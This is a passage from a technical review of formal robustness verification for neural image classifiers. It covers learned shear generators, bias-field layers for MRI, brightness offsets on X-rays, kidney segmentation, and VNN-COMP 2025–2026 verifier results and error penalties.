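
| Training | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, generated shear | Proved at δ = 0.05 | Proved at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
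| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The IRM and PGD classifiers have almost the same accuracy on sheared digits, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier proved twice as many specifications for PGD. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on changed images is not necessarily a good proxy for robustness. The results only partly support this, because an unproved specification may still be true. Adversarial training may make networks easier to verify rather than more robust, and a count of real counterexamples would have settled which.

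A certified rate at a single radius can also mislead. At δ = 0.05, IRM and PGD both have certified rates of about 91%, and IRM is well ahead of ordinary training. At δ = 0.1, IRM is well behind ordinary training, so which of the two looks better depends on the radius.

MDA has the best results by a wide margin on sheared digits and loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on unchanged ones. However, its training images and its specification come from the same generator. If that generator draws some slants badly, the classifier learns the bad versions and the verifier checks it against them. A fairer test would use digits sheared by the original software, or by a generator trained on other data.

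The results for ordinary training also differ between the two experiments. With the same network designs, the same change and δ = 0.1, the verifier proved 76% of the first 100 specifications in one experiment and 62.4% of the first 500 in the other. The choice of images alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Wu and colleagues don't explain it, but they may have retrained the networks. If so, the certified rate of a given design could vary by ten points or more between training runs.

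### How real the changes are

Wu and colleagues made every training pair with software, although their paper's title refers to robustness against "real-world" shifts. They took a clean image, chose a corruption strength at random and applied image-corruption code that other researchers had written to test classifiers. None of the foggy street images was photographed in fog, and no image came from a second camera. The experiments therefore test whether a verifier can handle a learned set of image changes, but not whether a generator can learn the changes a real device makes.

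The available software offered an unusually good way to check the generator. For a digit with a proof, one could apply the original shear at many strengths and see whether its classification ever changes. If it did, the learned set would have missed a real image change. The paper shows sample images from the generators but doesn't report this test.

The certified radius is also hard to interpret. A radius of 0.157 does not correspond to any stated angle of slant. The training strengths for shear ran from 0.2 to 1.0, so every training pair slanted the digit. A code of zero produces a typical change, probably a moderate slant, and a small radius covers that slant and others close to it. A proof at δ = 0.1 may well leave out both the upright digit and the most slanted ones. For rotation, the training range was −60 to 60 degrees, so the typical change is probably close to no rotation.

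The training procedure makes this problem worse. Wu and colleagues gave a weight of only 0.01 to the KL term, which pulls the codes of real changes towards zero, the code of the typical change. This low weight gives the generator more freedom to reproduce the changed images accurately, but also lets their codes lie far from zero, outside the small radii the verifier can handle.

Image size is a further obstacle for real scans. A greyscale medical image reduced to 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, 64 times as many as an MNIST digit, and a generator of the same type would need a sigmoid for each. The classifier would also have to be larger. The experiments do show that a solver can handle thousands of sigmoids when the classifier is tiny and the code is short.

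### A single line of codes

Later work verified larger images by allowing fewer changes at once. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* presents GCERT, which checks the codes on one straight line, so the verifier has one control instead of eight. For digits, GCERT also replaces the generator's final sigmoids with pairs of ReLUs that keep each pixel between 0 and 1. This makes the generator piecewise linear, so the verifier has no sigmoid curves to refine.

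On 100 MNIST digits, complete verification took 1 to 4 seconds per image. GCERT can also give results in familiar units, such as degrees of rotation. A classifier with three fully connected layers gave the same prediction up to an average rotation of 41.1°. For a classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the average was 72.3°, and training the same design on rotated, shifted and resized digits raised it to 90.0°.

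These angles describe digits that the generator rotated. To check the generator, the paper drew the smallest rectangle around each generated digit and tested whether the rectangle's position, size and angle changed gradually along the line. All the checks passed. The paper did not compare the pixels with those of a digit rotated by ordinary software, because different programs fill in the rotated pixels differently. So the remaining distance between generated and real images, which a proof has to allow for, is unknown here too.

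GCERT's largest images were colour photographs from a car's dashboard camera, with 256 × 128 pixels, or 32 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph. A generator added rain or fog, and the specification required a network to keep its steering decision. For 500 photographs, the share of successful proofs was:

| Weather | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
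| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

At this size the verifier used bounds without splitting or refinement, so some of the failures may be spurious. The weather generator could learn from unmatched pictures of sunny and rainy days, which carries the risk already described for unpaired hospital scans. According to the paper, the certification tools of 2023 could not handle face images of 256 × 256 pixels.

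A line of codes could represent a gradual change from one scanner's style to another's, but it would not cover a device with the noise of one scanner and the contrast of the other.

### Generators in place of a camera

Much of the recent work verifies controllers for vehicles. A generator replaces the camera and produces the image expected at each vehicle position, and the verifier checks how the controller responds. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, joins an image generator to a driving controller and searches regions of the generator's latent space. It treats this as equivalent to searching the images themselves, which is true only for images that the generator can reproduce exactly.

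Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to decide for each cell whether the car always stops in time. The camera images had 32 × 32 pixels. With a greyscale generator, the method of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them, finding that 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained a failure.

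This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the cells that the earlier method could not decide. The figure doesn't apply directly to a classifier, because a braking proof must follow the car through many successive images. But it shows how much computing time the last undecided cases can take, even with tiny images.

For colour images, the verification problem built on the existing generator did not fit in the processor's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced that generator, which had 3.86 million parameters, with one that had 29,000, and decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. The smaller generator also reproduced held-out images more accurately, with a typical error per value of 0.118 instead of 0.191. A small generator can therefore be accurate, at least when the scene is simple and the training images come from a simulator.

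The new generator's controls are known physical quantities, such as lighting, that the simulator recorded with each image, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. A medical version could use recorded scanner settings, such as tube voltage or echo time, and its certificates would then be in terms radiographers know. It could not do this for a manufacturer's undisclosed processing, which has no recorded setting.

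Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. The number of cells their method could prove in 10 hours also depended on the type of network. It proved 120 for a convolutional network and 55 for a network of similar size that used attention, the operation at the core of vision transformers. For a larger attention network, which judged distances more than twice as accurately, it proved 10.

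None of these experiments uses a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many current image tools. A diffusion model typically makes an image by running a large network many times in a row, and a deterministic proof would have to carry its bounds through every run. Statistical methods avoid this because they only need to run the networks on samples. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) takes this approach with a generator. It adds random noise to the code and certifies the answer of the resulting smoothed classifier, not that of the original one.

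## Experiments verifying medical networks against acquisition formulas

A generator adds thousands of nonlinear units in front of the classifier, which helps explain why the experiments on learned perturbation sets used only digits and small photographs. Verifying against an acquisition formula can take far less computation. The formula for the MRI bias field adds a single linear layer, and verifiers have used it on classifiers with millions of ReLUs.

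### The bias field as a linear layer

Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, model the bias field as a smooth pattern that multiplies the image. In the third-order version, the multiplier is a polynomial in a pixel's position. If u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical positions as fractions of the image's width and height, the multiplier is

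M(u, v) = the sum of aₜ,ₛ·uᵗ·vˢ for t and s from 0 to 3.

This gives 16 coefficients. The image is unchanged when the constant coefficient a₀,₀ is 1 and the others are zero.

The polynomial's curvature across the image doesn't complicate the proof, because each changed pixel x·M(u, v) is a weighted sum of the polynomial's 16 coefficients. For a given scan, the pixel's brightness x and position (u, v) are known, so the weights x·uᵗ·vˢ are fixed. A verifier can put these weights into a linear layer in front of the classifier and treat the coefficients as the input, which leaves the proof with 16 input variables however many pixels the scan has.

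The four-pixel image from the theory section shows what this gains. Its pixels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, at positions u = ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. With a first-order field, a₀ + a₁u, the toy classifier's score is

−0.4a₀ − 0.5a₁,

and the answer is correct when the score is below −0.3. If a₀ can differ from 1, and a₁ from 0, by at most ε, the highest score is −0.4 + 0.9ε. The certified radius is therefore about 0.111. A verifier that recorded only the lowest and highest value of each pixel would get a highest score of −0.4 + 3.5ε and a radius of 0.029, about a quarter as large.

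The full definition also allows adding a second polynomial to the image. A uniform change in brightness or contrast is the simplest case, with one constant coefficient.

Each scan needs its own network because the scan's pixels are part of the layer's weights. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar benchmark, in which each photograph has its own 16-input network built around a CIFAR-10 classifier with 363,000 parameters.

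Henriksen and colleagues added the bias-field layer to an existing verifier, VeriNet, along with GPU support and a preliminary round of linear bounds. Their tool, VeriNetBF, can also split the ranges of the coefficients, which is practical with 16 inputs but not with thousands of pixels. It could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, though it did not necessarily complete a proof for every image. By comparison, Wu and colleagues' largest digit classifier had 192 ReLUs. The training data for Henriksen and colleagues' networks came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and fastMRI (a collection of MRI data from New York University).

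### Which bias fields the set contains

The usefulness of such a proof depends on the limits set on the coefficients. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, use the limits from the 2021 paper, which keep the constant coefficient between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and each of the other 15 between −ε/15 and ε/15. They test values of ε from 1 to 40 without stating a unit. These are probably percentages, since the competition benchmark uses an ε of 0.06 and a literal value of 40 would multiply some pixels by 41.

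With ε = 40%, the multiplier can range from 0.6 to 1.4 in the corner where u and v are zero. In the opposite corner, all 16 terms can add up, so the range is 0.2 to 1.8. This is far more than the 10–20% that Hoffmann gives as the usual size of a bias field.

Yet the same set leaves out some simple fields of ordinary size. Suppose the multiplier falls linearly from 1 at the left edge to 0.9 at the right in every row. Its only nonzero coefficient besides the constant is −0.1, on the term u, but the limit for that coefficient is 0.4/15, or about 0.027, so the set contains this field only at about a quarter of its strength. Large variations are possible only when many coefficients add up, and they are greatest towards one corner. A verifier could therefore return an unrealistic counterexample in one corner and still miss an ordinary left-to-right field.

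This problem comes from the limits. The linear layer would work just as well with limits fitted to measured bias fields, or with smooth patterns that treat all four corners alike.

### Training networks to withstand bias fields

An ordinarily trained network may be too sensitive for any useful proof. Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore include bounds on the bias field's effect in the training itself. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they consider the loss

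Σ over wrong categories i of max over a of max(0, fᵢ − f_y),

where a stands for the coefficients, f_y for the correct category's score and fᵢ for a wrong category's score. The exact maximum over a is too slow to compute, so they compute an upper bound on this loss, multiply it by a weight α and add the result to the ordinary training loss. Once the bounds prove that an image keeps its correct answer, the extra loss for that image is zero.

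Henriksen and Lomuscio's baseline is a leading method for training against pixel changes. It bounds each hidden unit between a lowest and a highest value, then uses linear bounds for the final scores. They prove that, for a brightness offset, these intervals are exactly as wide as for independent pixel changes of the same size. The baseline therefore loses most of the benefit of having a few coefficients shared across pixels. Their alternative bounds the hidden units with linear functions of the coefficients, which preserve the connection between pixels.

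The alternative is practical because there are so few coefficients. It takes roughly as much computation as n_b + 2nᵢ + 3 ordinary passes through the network, where nᵢ is the number of inputs and n_b is the number of final bounds. That is about 39 passes for four categories and 16 coefficients, but it would be about 32,800 if every pixel of a 128 × 128 image were a separate input.

They tested both methods on a public set of 7,023 brain MRI slices in four tumour categories. The classifier had 17 million parameters and 311,000 ReLUs. With ordinary training, it classified 97.8% of the test images correctly. The table gives each network's certified rate, the percentage of all test images for which the bounds proved a correct answer under every field in the set. For the two robust training methods, it also gives the accuracy on unchanged images.

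| ε | Ordinary: certified | Baseline: certified | Baseline: accuracy | New method: certified | New method: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 92.1% | 97.2% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 71.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 44.3% | 87.4% | 96.6% | 97.4% |

On the MRI data at ε = 40, the new method's certified rate was 52 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and it kept nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy. The "up to 31%" in the paper's abstract refers to CIFAR-10, where the best certified rates at ε = 40 were 66.1% for the new method and 35.2% for the baseline. The gain was larger on MRI, possibly because sorting brain slices into four classes is easier than sorting photographs into ten.

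The network trained for ε = 40 also has a higher certified rate than the one trained for ε = 20. Its proofs for ε = 40 hold for ε = 20 as well, because the smaller set lies inside the larger one, so it would be the better choice for both. An average pass through the training data took 5 seconds with ordinary training, about 60 with the baseline and about 140 with the new method.

The certified rates are lower bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio computed them with the same linear bounds that the new method uses in training, without splitting any cases. A complete verifier might have certified more images for the other two kinds of network, which were not trained with these bounds. The ordinary network's certified rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that a bias field can change every answer. But loose bounds cannot explain the whole gap at ε = 40, because the baseline network misclassified 12.6%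 of the images before any change.

None of these images came from a second scanner, so the results don't show whether the trained network would lose less accuracy on one. A bias field is a plausible cause of some of the MRI losses that Guo and colleagues measured, since rescaling an image's overall brightness doesn't remove an uneven field. The set doesn't cover changes in tissue contrast, such as those from a different echo time.

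### Brightness offsets on X-rays and skin images

*Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam at Vanderbilt University, compares two verifiers on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia and skin images in seven categories, all reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. For each dataset, the researchers trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a small convolutional network. Accuracy was about 83% on the X-rays and 69–71% on the skin images.

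The study compares independent pixel changes with a brightness offset, which changes every pixel by the same amount and clips the result at black and white. For each dataset, network, type of change and size of change, both Marabou and α,β-CROWN checked 20 images that the network had classified correctly, for a total of 320 problems and 640 runs. Marabou had 120 seconds per problem.

Marabou and α,β-CROWN never contradicted each other. They proved the same 200 specifications and found counterexamples to the same 49. Marabou left the other 71 undecided. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 62 of these and proved 6, so its advantage on these problems was mainly in finding misclassified images. Since a brightness offset has only one parameter, an ordinary search over its values might have found many of those failures too.

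DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness offsets expose more severe failures than pixel changes and are harder to verify. The counts in their bar chart seem to support this:

| Change | Sizes on X-rays | Sizes on skin images | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 248 | 39 | 33 |
| Brightness offset | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 168 | 106 | 46 |

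Sizes are given in steps on a scale from 0 to 255. On the X-rays, both brightness offsets were larger than either pixel change. More failures under larger changes are not evidence that the type of change matters.

Only the skin images allow a comparison at equal size, with both changes limited to 5. For the convolutional network, brightness offsets were easier to decide than pixel changes. Under brightness offsets, 21 of 40 runs had a counterexample, 8 had a proof and 11 were undecided. Under pixel changes, 14 had a counterexample, 4 had a proof and 22 were undecided. For the fully connected network, the counterexample counts were almost the same, with 7 under brightness offsets and 6 under pixel changes.

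Every brightness offset of at most 5 is also a permitted pixel change, so a brightness counterexample must also violate the pixel specification for that image. The fully connected network's brightness and pixel results therefore cannot both be right if they concern the same 20 images. Seven runs found brightness counterexamples, and each image had only two runs, so the counterexamples cover at least four images. Neither tool should have proved the pixel specification for those images, so at least eight pixel runs should have ended without a proof. But 34 of the 40 pixel runs ended in a proof, leaving only six without one. Perhaps the images differed between the two settings, or one of the specifications did not match its description.

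The paper's totals are also inconsistent. The text and the bar chart give 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknown results, but the figures in the comparison between the two tools add up to 406, 160 and 74. Both sets total 640, so the discrepancy may come from two versions of the experiment.

The study is still useful as a comparison of tools on medical images, but its evidence on brightness is weak. A fairer test would use the same images and equal limits, and put the offset into a one-input layer like the one for bias fields. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam note that standard verification pipelines usually take a separate range for each pixel, a difficulty this layer would also avoid.

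### Slices and volumes in NNV

NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt, uses the star sets described earlier, which add weighted fixed images to a central image. For a bias field on one MRI slice, the 16 fixed images would each be the scan multiplied by one of the terms uᵗvˢ.

CT and MRI scans usually contain many slices, and some classifiers process the whole volume at once. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the toolbox, which extends star sets to volumes and videos under the name VolumeStar. A VolumeStar has the same definition as the earlier star sets, except that its central image and fixed images are three-dimensional, and it still passes through convolutions without losing accuracy.

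The memory a star set needs depends largely on the type of change. If every voxel of a 32 × 32 × 32 volume can vary independently, the star set needs 32,768 fixed volumes, but for a third-order bias field in three dimensions it needs only 4³ = 64.

The toolbox's documentation doesn't take advantage of this. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from the group behind NNV, has code templates for organ classifiers on single slices and for classifiers of whole volumes. It suggests first checking that the network classifies the original image correctly, then running the network on the darkest and brightest images in the set, and starting the full analysis only if all the answers are correct. The second check can find a failure with little computation, but passing it doesn't prove that the network classifies the images in between correctly.

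For noise, the template lets each pixel vary within a fixed range, which is reasonable because noise differs from pixel to pixel. For a bias field, it multiplies the scan by the lowest and highest fields and lets each pixel take any value between the two results. The field no longer has to be smooth, so neighbouring pixels can vary in opposite directions. In the four-pixel example, this reduced the certified radius from 0.111 to 0.029.

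The template handles gamma correction the same way. Gamma correction raises every pixel's brightness to the same power γ, which brightens the image when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1. If γ can vary from 0.9 to 1.1, the four-pixel image scores between about −0.41 and −0.39, so the answer stays "healthy". If each pixel can instead vary separately within its own range, the pixel values 0.235, 0.365, 0.631 and 0.782 are also allowed. That image scores −0.28, which counts as "tumour", although no single γ produces it.

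A star set cannot represent gamma correction exactly, because a pixel's brightness is a curved function of γ. But the set could keep γ as a shared variable and enclose each pixel's curve between two straight lines, as verifiers do for sigmoids. Over a short range of γ the curves are nearly straight, so this approximation would lose little accuracy.

VeriVITAL gives no results for these templates. Tumlin and colleagues' volume experiment used four-frame videos of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 1, 2 or 3 steps out of 255. At each of these sizes, NNV proved 7 of 10 cases, in a little over half a minute on average, and left the other three undecided. The paper's passage headed "Medical Imaging Classification" describes networks that outline the lungs on X-rays rather than classify images, and its guarantees are probabilistic. *NNV3* therefore reports no deterministic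 proof for a medical classifier.

### Segmentation results

Most other formal work on medical images concerns segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel or voxel instead of the whole image. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, applied three-dimensional star sets to a network that marks kidneys. They trained the network on 30 cases, reduced each scan to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels and analysed three scans.

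One of Stuart and Duggirala's changes imitates beam hardening, a CT artefact. Tissue absorbs low-energy X-rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the beam's average energy rises as it passes through the body, and the centre of the reconstructed image can look too dark. They model this with a fixed pattern that is strongest at the centre and fades to zero at the edges. A single variable sets the pattern's strength, as in the bias-field formula.

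The analysis could check only very narrow ranges of darkening. When the centre of one layer was darkened by 50 to 51 units on a scale of 0 to 255, the analysis took 15 to 84 hours per scan. It proved that 18 to 27 voxels changed label, in scans where the network had marked 75 to 158 voxels as kidney. Some of these voxels were in layers that had not been darkened. When the range was widened to 50 to 150 units and more layers were darkened, the computer ran out of memory on all three scans.

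Even a change with one variable is hard to verify because the method adds a new variable for each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. By the last layer, there were between 821 and 1,278 variables. The analysis also solves two optimisation problems for each voxel after every convolution. Splitting the original variable's range into short pieces might have kept the inputs to most ReLUs on one side of zero. VeriNetBF can do this, but Stuart and Duggirala did not try it.

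Another of their changes, called darkening, is less realistic than its name suggests. In their worked example, a darkening factor of 0.005 reduces a voxel's brightness from 200 to between 0 and 1, which nearly erases the voxel instead of darkening it by half a percent.

Stuart and Duggirala argue that the standard file format for verification problems cannot express beam hardening, because many voxels depend on one variable. The competition benchmark for bias fields had already avoided this limitation by putting the formula into the network. Stuart and Duggirala also describe their work as the first verification of robustness on medical imaging data, although work on verifying the fastMRI and brain-tumour classifiers came earlier.

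Vanderbilt also has a project on MRI segmentation, *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024). It reports worst-case guarantees for a network that marks multiple sclerosis lesions, but the project summary gives no figures. One stated aim is to evaluate verification methods on scans of different types from different sites, which would bring the field closer to the problem of changing scanners.

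### Refinement, a medical classifier and real scanner data

None of the studies discussed so far combines a refinement method, a medical classifier and changes measured on real scanners. The closest ones each lack at least one of these:

| Study | Network | Refinement | Source of the changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | digit and photograph classifiers | tightens sigmoid bounds, splits ReLUs | generator trained on software changes |
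| Henriksen and colleagues | classifiers, one trained on fastMRI | splits coefficient ranges | polynomial |
| Henriksen and Lomuscio | brain-tumour classifier | none | polynomial |
| DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam | X-ray and skin classifiers | splits cases | brightness offset |
| Stuart and Duggirala | kidney segmentation | none | fixed patterns |

If splitting cases counts as refinement, two of these studies already apply it to medical classifiers. Their original images came from real devices, but a formula produced every changed version. None of these studies includes a second scan of the same patient.

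With paired scans, a bias-field set would be easier to check than a learned one. The changed image is linear in the coefficients, so ordinary least squares finds the field that brings the first scan closest to the second. The fitted coefficients and the remaining distance correspond to the code length and the generator's error for a learned set. The scans must be aligned first, or a small movement of the patient would look like a change in brightness.

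In the theory section, a second device turned the four-pixel image into 0.26, 0.44, 0.66 and 0.84. The best-fitting first-order field has a₀ = 1.24 and a₁ = −0.19, and leaves a distance of 0.028. The proof covered only coefficients within 0.111 of their original values, so it does not cover this field. The toy classifier labels the second device's image correctly, with a score of −0.36, but the bias-field proof cannot establish that.

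## Verifier competitions: which networks can be checked and how often tools err

Developers who test their own verifier also choose the networks, specifications and time limits. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has given every tool the same problems each year since 2020. Comparing the tools' answers also exposes some that are wrong.

### Rules and the 2026 results

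Each problem, called an instance, has its own time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150, which cancels fifteen right ones. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 there, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. A negative total counts as zero.

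Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in the main part of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Score | Right answers | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
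| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2024 and 2025, and decided 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came second with 92% and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both tools compute linear bounds on a GPU and use branch and bound when the bounds are too loose. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting any cases. It still decided 46% of the instances.

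A verifier can rank well in the competition with more errors than a hospital could accept. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, which brought its points there to −3,270. The score for a benchmark could not go below zero, so those errors lowered its total by at most 100 of the 2,400 available points, and it came fourth overall.

### The distribution-shift benchmark

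The developers of Marabou, the solver in Wu and colleagues' refinement loop, contributed a benchmark called "real-world distribution shifts", which comes directly from the work on learned perturbation sets. Each instance joins a shear generator to a handwritten-digit classifier. The network has 792 inputs, which matches the 784 pixels of the original digit plus an eight-number code.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the previous year's results for the same benchmark. The benchmark had 72 instances in both years, and the average time limit in 2026 was five minutes. The table gives the number of proofs plus the number of counterexamples.

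| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 65 + 7 | 64 + 8 |
| CORA | 65 + 7 | 64 + 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 65 + 7 | 64 + 8 |
| PyRAT | 64 + 7 | 64 + 8 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 64 + 8 |
| n2v | did not enter | 64 + 8 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 53 + 8 |
| NNV | 50 + 4 | 49 + 8 |
| SobolBox | no result | 0 + 8 |
| ACT | did not enter | 64 + 1, and 7 penalties |
| Agate | did not enter | 0 + 0, and 8 penalties |

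Six tools decided every instance in 2026, so the benchmark no longer separates the strong ones. Even SuperSimple decided 61 of the 72 instances, so most didn't need any splitting. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs took less than a second. Wu and colleagues' loop averaged 1.5 to 3 minutes on similar networks, but it ran on a CPU and at the largest radius it could certify, so the times are not directly comparable.

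*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) ranks Marabou third overall, but Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so the two latest competitions don't compare the refinement loop with the winning methods. They show that a learned set is no longer a serious obstacle for small classifiers of 784-pixel images. They are not evidence about scanners, because the generator learned its shear from software.

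### Bias fields and camera movements

The competition's bias-field benchmark dates from 2022. It uses 16-input networks, CIFAR-10 photographs and a field of size 0.06. If the coefficients have the same limits as in Henriksen and Lomuscio's work, brightness can change by 6% in one corner of the image and by 12% in the opposite corner.

Some of these instances were reused in 2026 in Relusplitter, a benchmark that makes old problems harder. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative, which gives the verifier more cases to consider. The 120 instances also draw on three other old benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues don't report the bias-field results separately. However, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, including every bias-field instance. PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52. A year earlier, α,β-CROWN had solved 78% of a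 larger version of the benchmark.

In another benchmark, MetaRoom, the classifier has to recognise an indoor object after the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The specification also records only the lowest and highest value each pixel can reach, so it allows combinations of pixel values that no single camera position could produce.

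VNN-LIB 2.0, a file format released in 2026, may make such specifications easier to write. Stuart and Duggirala had complained that the old format could not express beam hardening, where many voxels depend on one variable. The new version adds linear relations between variables, so a specification should now be able to state that dependence directly.

### Image size, architecture and the size of the change

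The next table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on the image classifiers most relevant to medical use. The time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Network | Values per image | Time limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet, 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| Vision transformer | 2 or 3 layers, 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
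| Hard certified training | convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 3,072 or more | 360 s | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
| VGG-16 | convolutional, 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages depend heavily on how the designers chose the images. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that simple linear bounds could already verify. For the certified-training benchmark, they first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. They took 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances from the problems it had failed to decide, although it ran out of time on only 5% of all 60,000 problems.

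Unfinished proofs can distort comparisons between networks. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified rate of 66.0%, and a wider version had 60.3%. The wider network's lower rate may be due to timeouts, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% of the narrower network's. If at least three quarters of the undecided specifications are true for each network, the wider one is more robust.

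Medical classifiers often use standard networks such as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks have a similar design but about a tenth as many parameters, and their inputs have about a fiftieth as many values as a colour image of that size. The gap is wider for vision transformers, whose standard base model has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the competition's transformers. Even on those small transformers, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances undecided, although each pixel could change by only one step out of 255.

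VGG-16 is an exception. It takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications. Some of these let only one pixel change, and others let all of them change. When few pixels can change, or the changes are very small, most ReLU inputs keep the same sign, so the verifier has few cases to split. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the perturbation set as well as the size of the network. This is encouraging for acquisition formulas with a few controls, and it is consistent with Henriksen and Lomuscio's success with a brain-tumour classifier of 17 million parameters.

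Training for provable robustness against independent pixel changes also reduces accuracy. The certified-training networks for CIFAR-10 classified 84–85% of unchanged photographs correctly when trained for changes of 2 steps out of 255, but only 57–58% when trained for 8 steps. Training for bias fields barely reduced the accuracy of Henriksen and Lomuscio's network, but that network had only four categories to distinguish.

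### Wrong answers

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If the organisers run the network on it and confirm the violation, the tools that reported a proof lose 150 points. A tool is therefore penalised for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The penalty counts mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, and only a false proof would make an unsafe classifier look safe. Most of Agate's 955 penalties were probably for missing or invalid counterexamples, because its developer found a last-minute bug that had corrupted its counterexamples. ACT's seven penalties on the distribution-shift benchmark were all for specifications that did not hold, but the published tables don't show whether ACT reported a proof or supplied an invalid counterexample.

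A lack of penalties can also be weak evidence that a tool's proofs are correct. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalty. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a search found a misclassified version, so few of the remaining instances could expose a false proof. Two years earlier, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou was unsound on the same benchmark. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no violation existed when one did.

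Two benchmarks test tools for this kind of error. SAT ReLU turns each random logic formula into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true. The correct answer is known for all 100 formulas, half of which can be made true. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on this benchmark and CORA received one.

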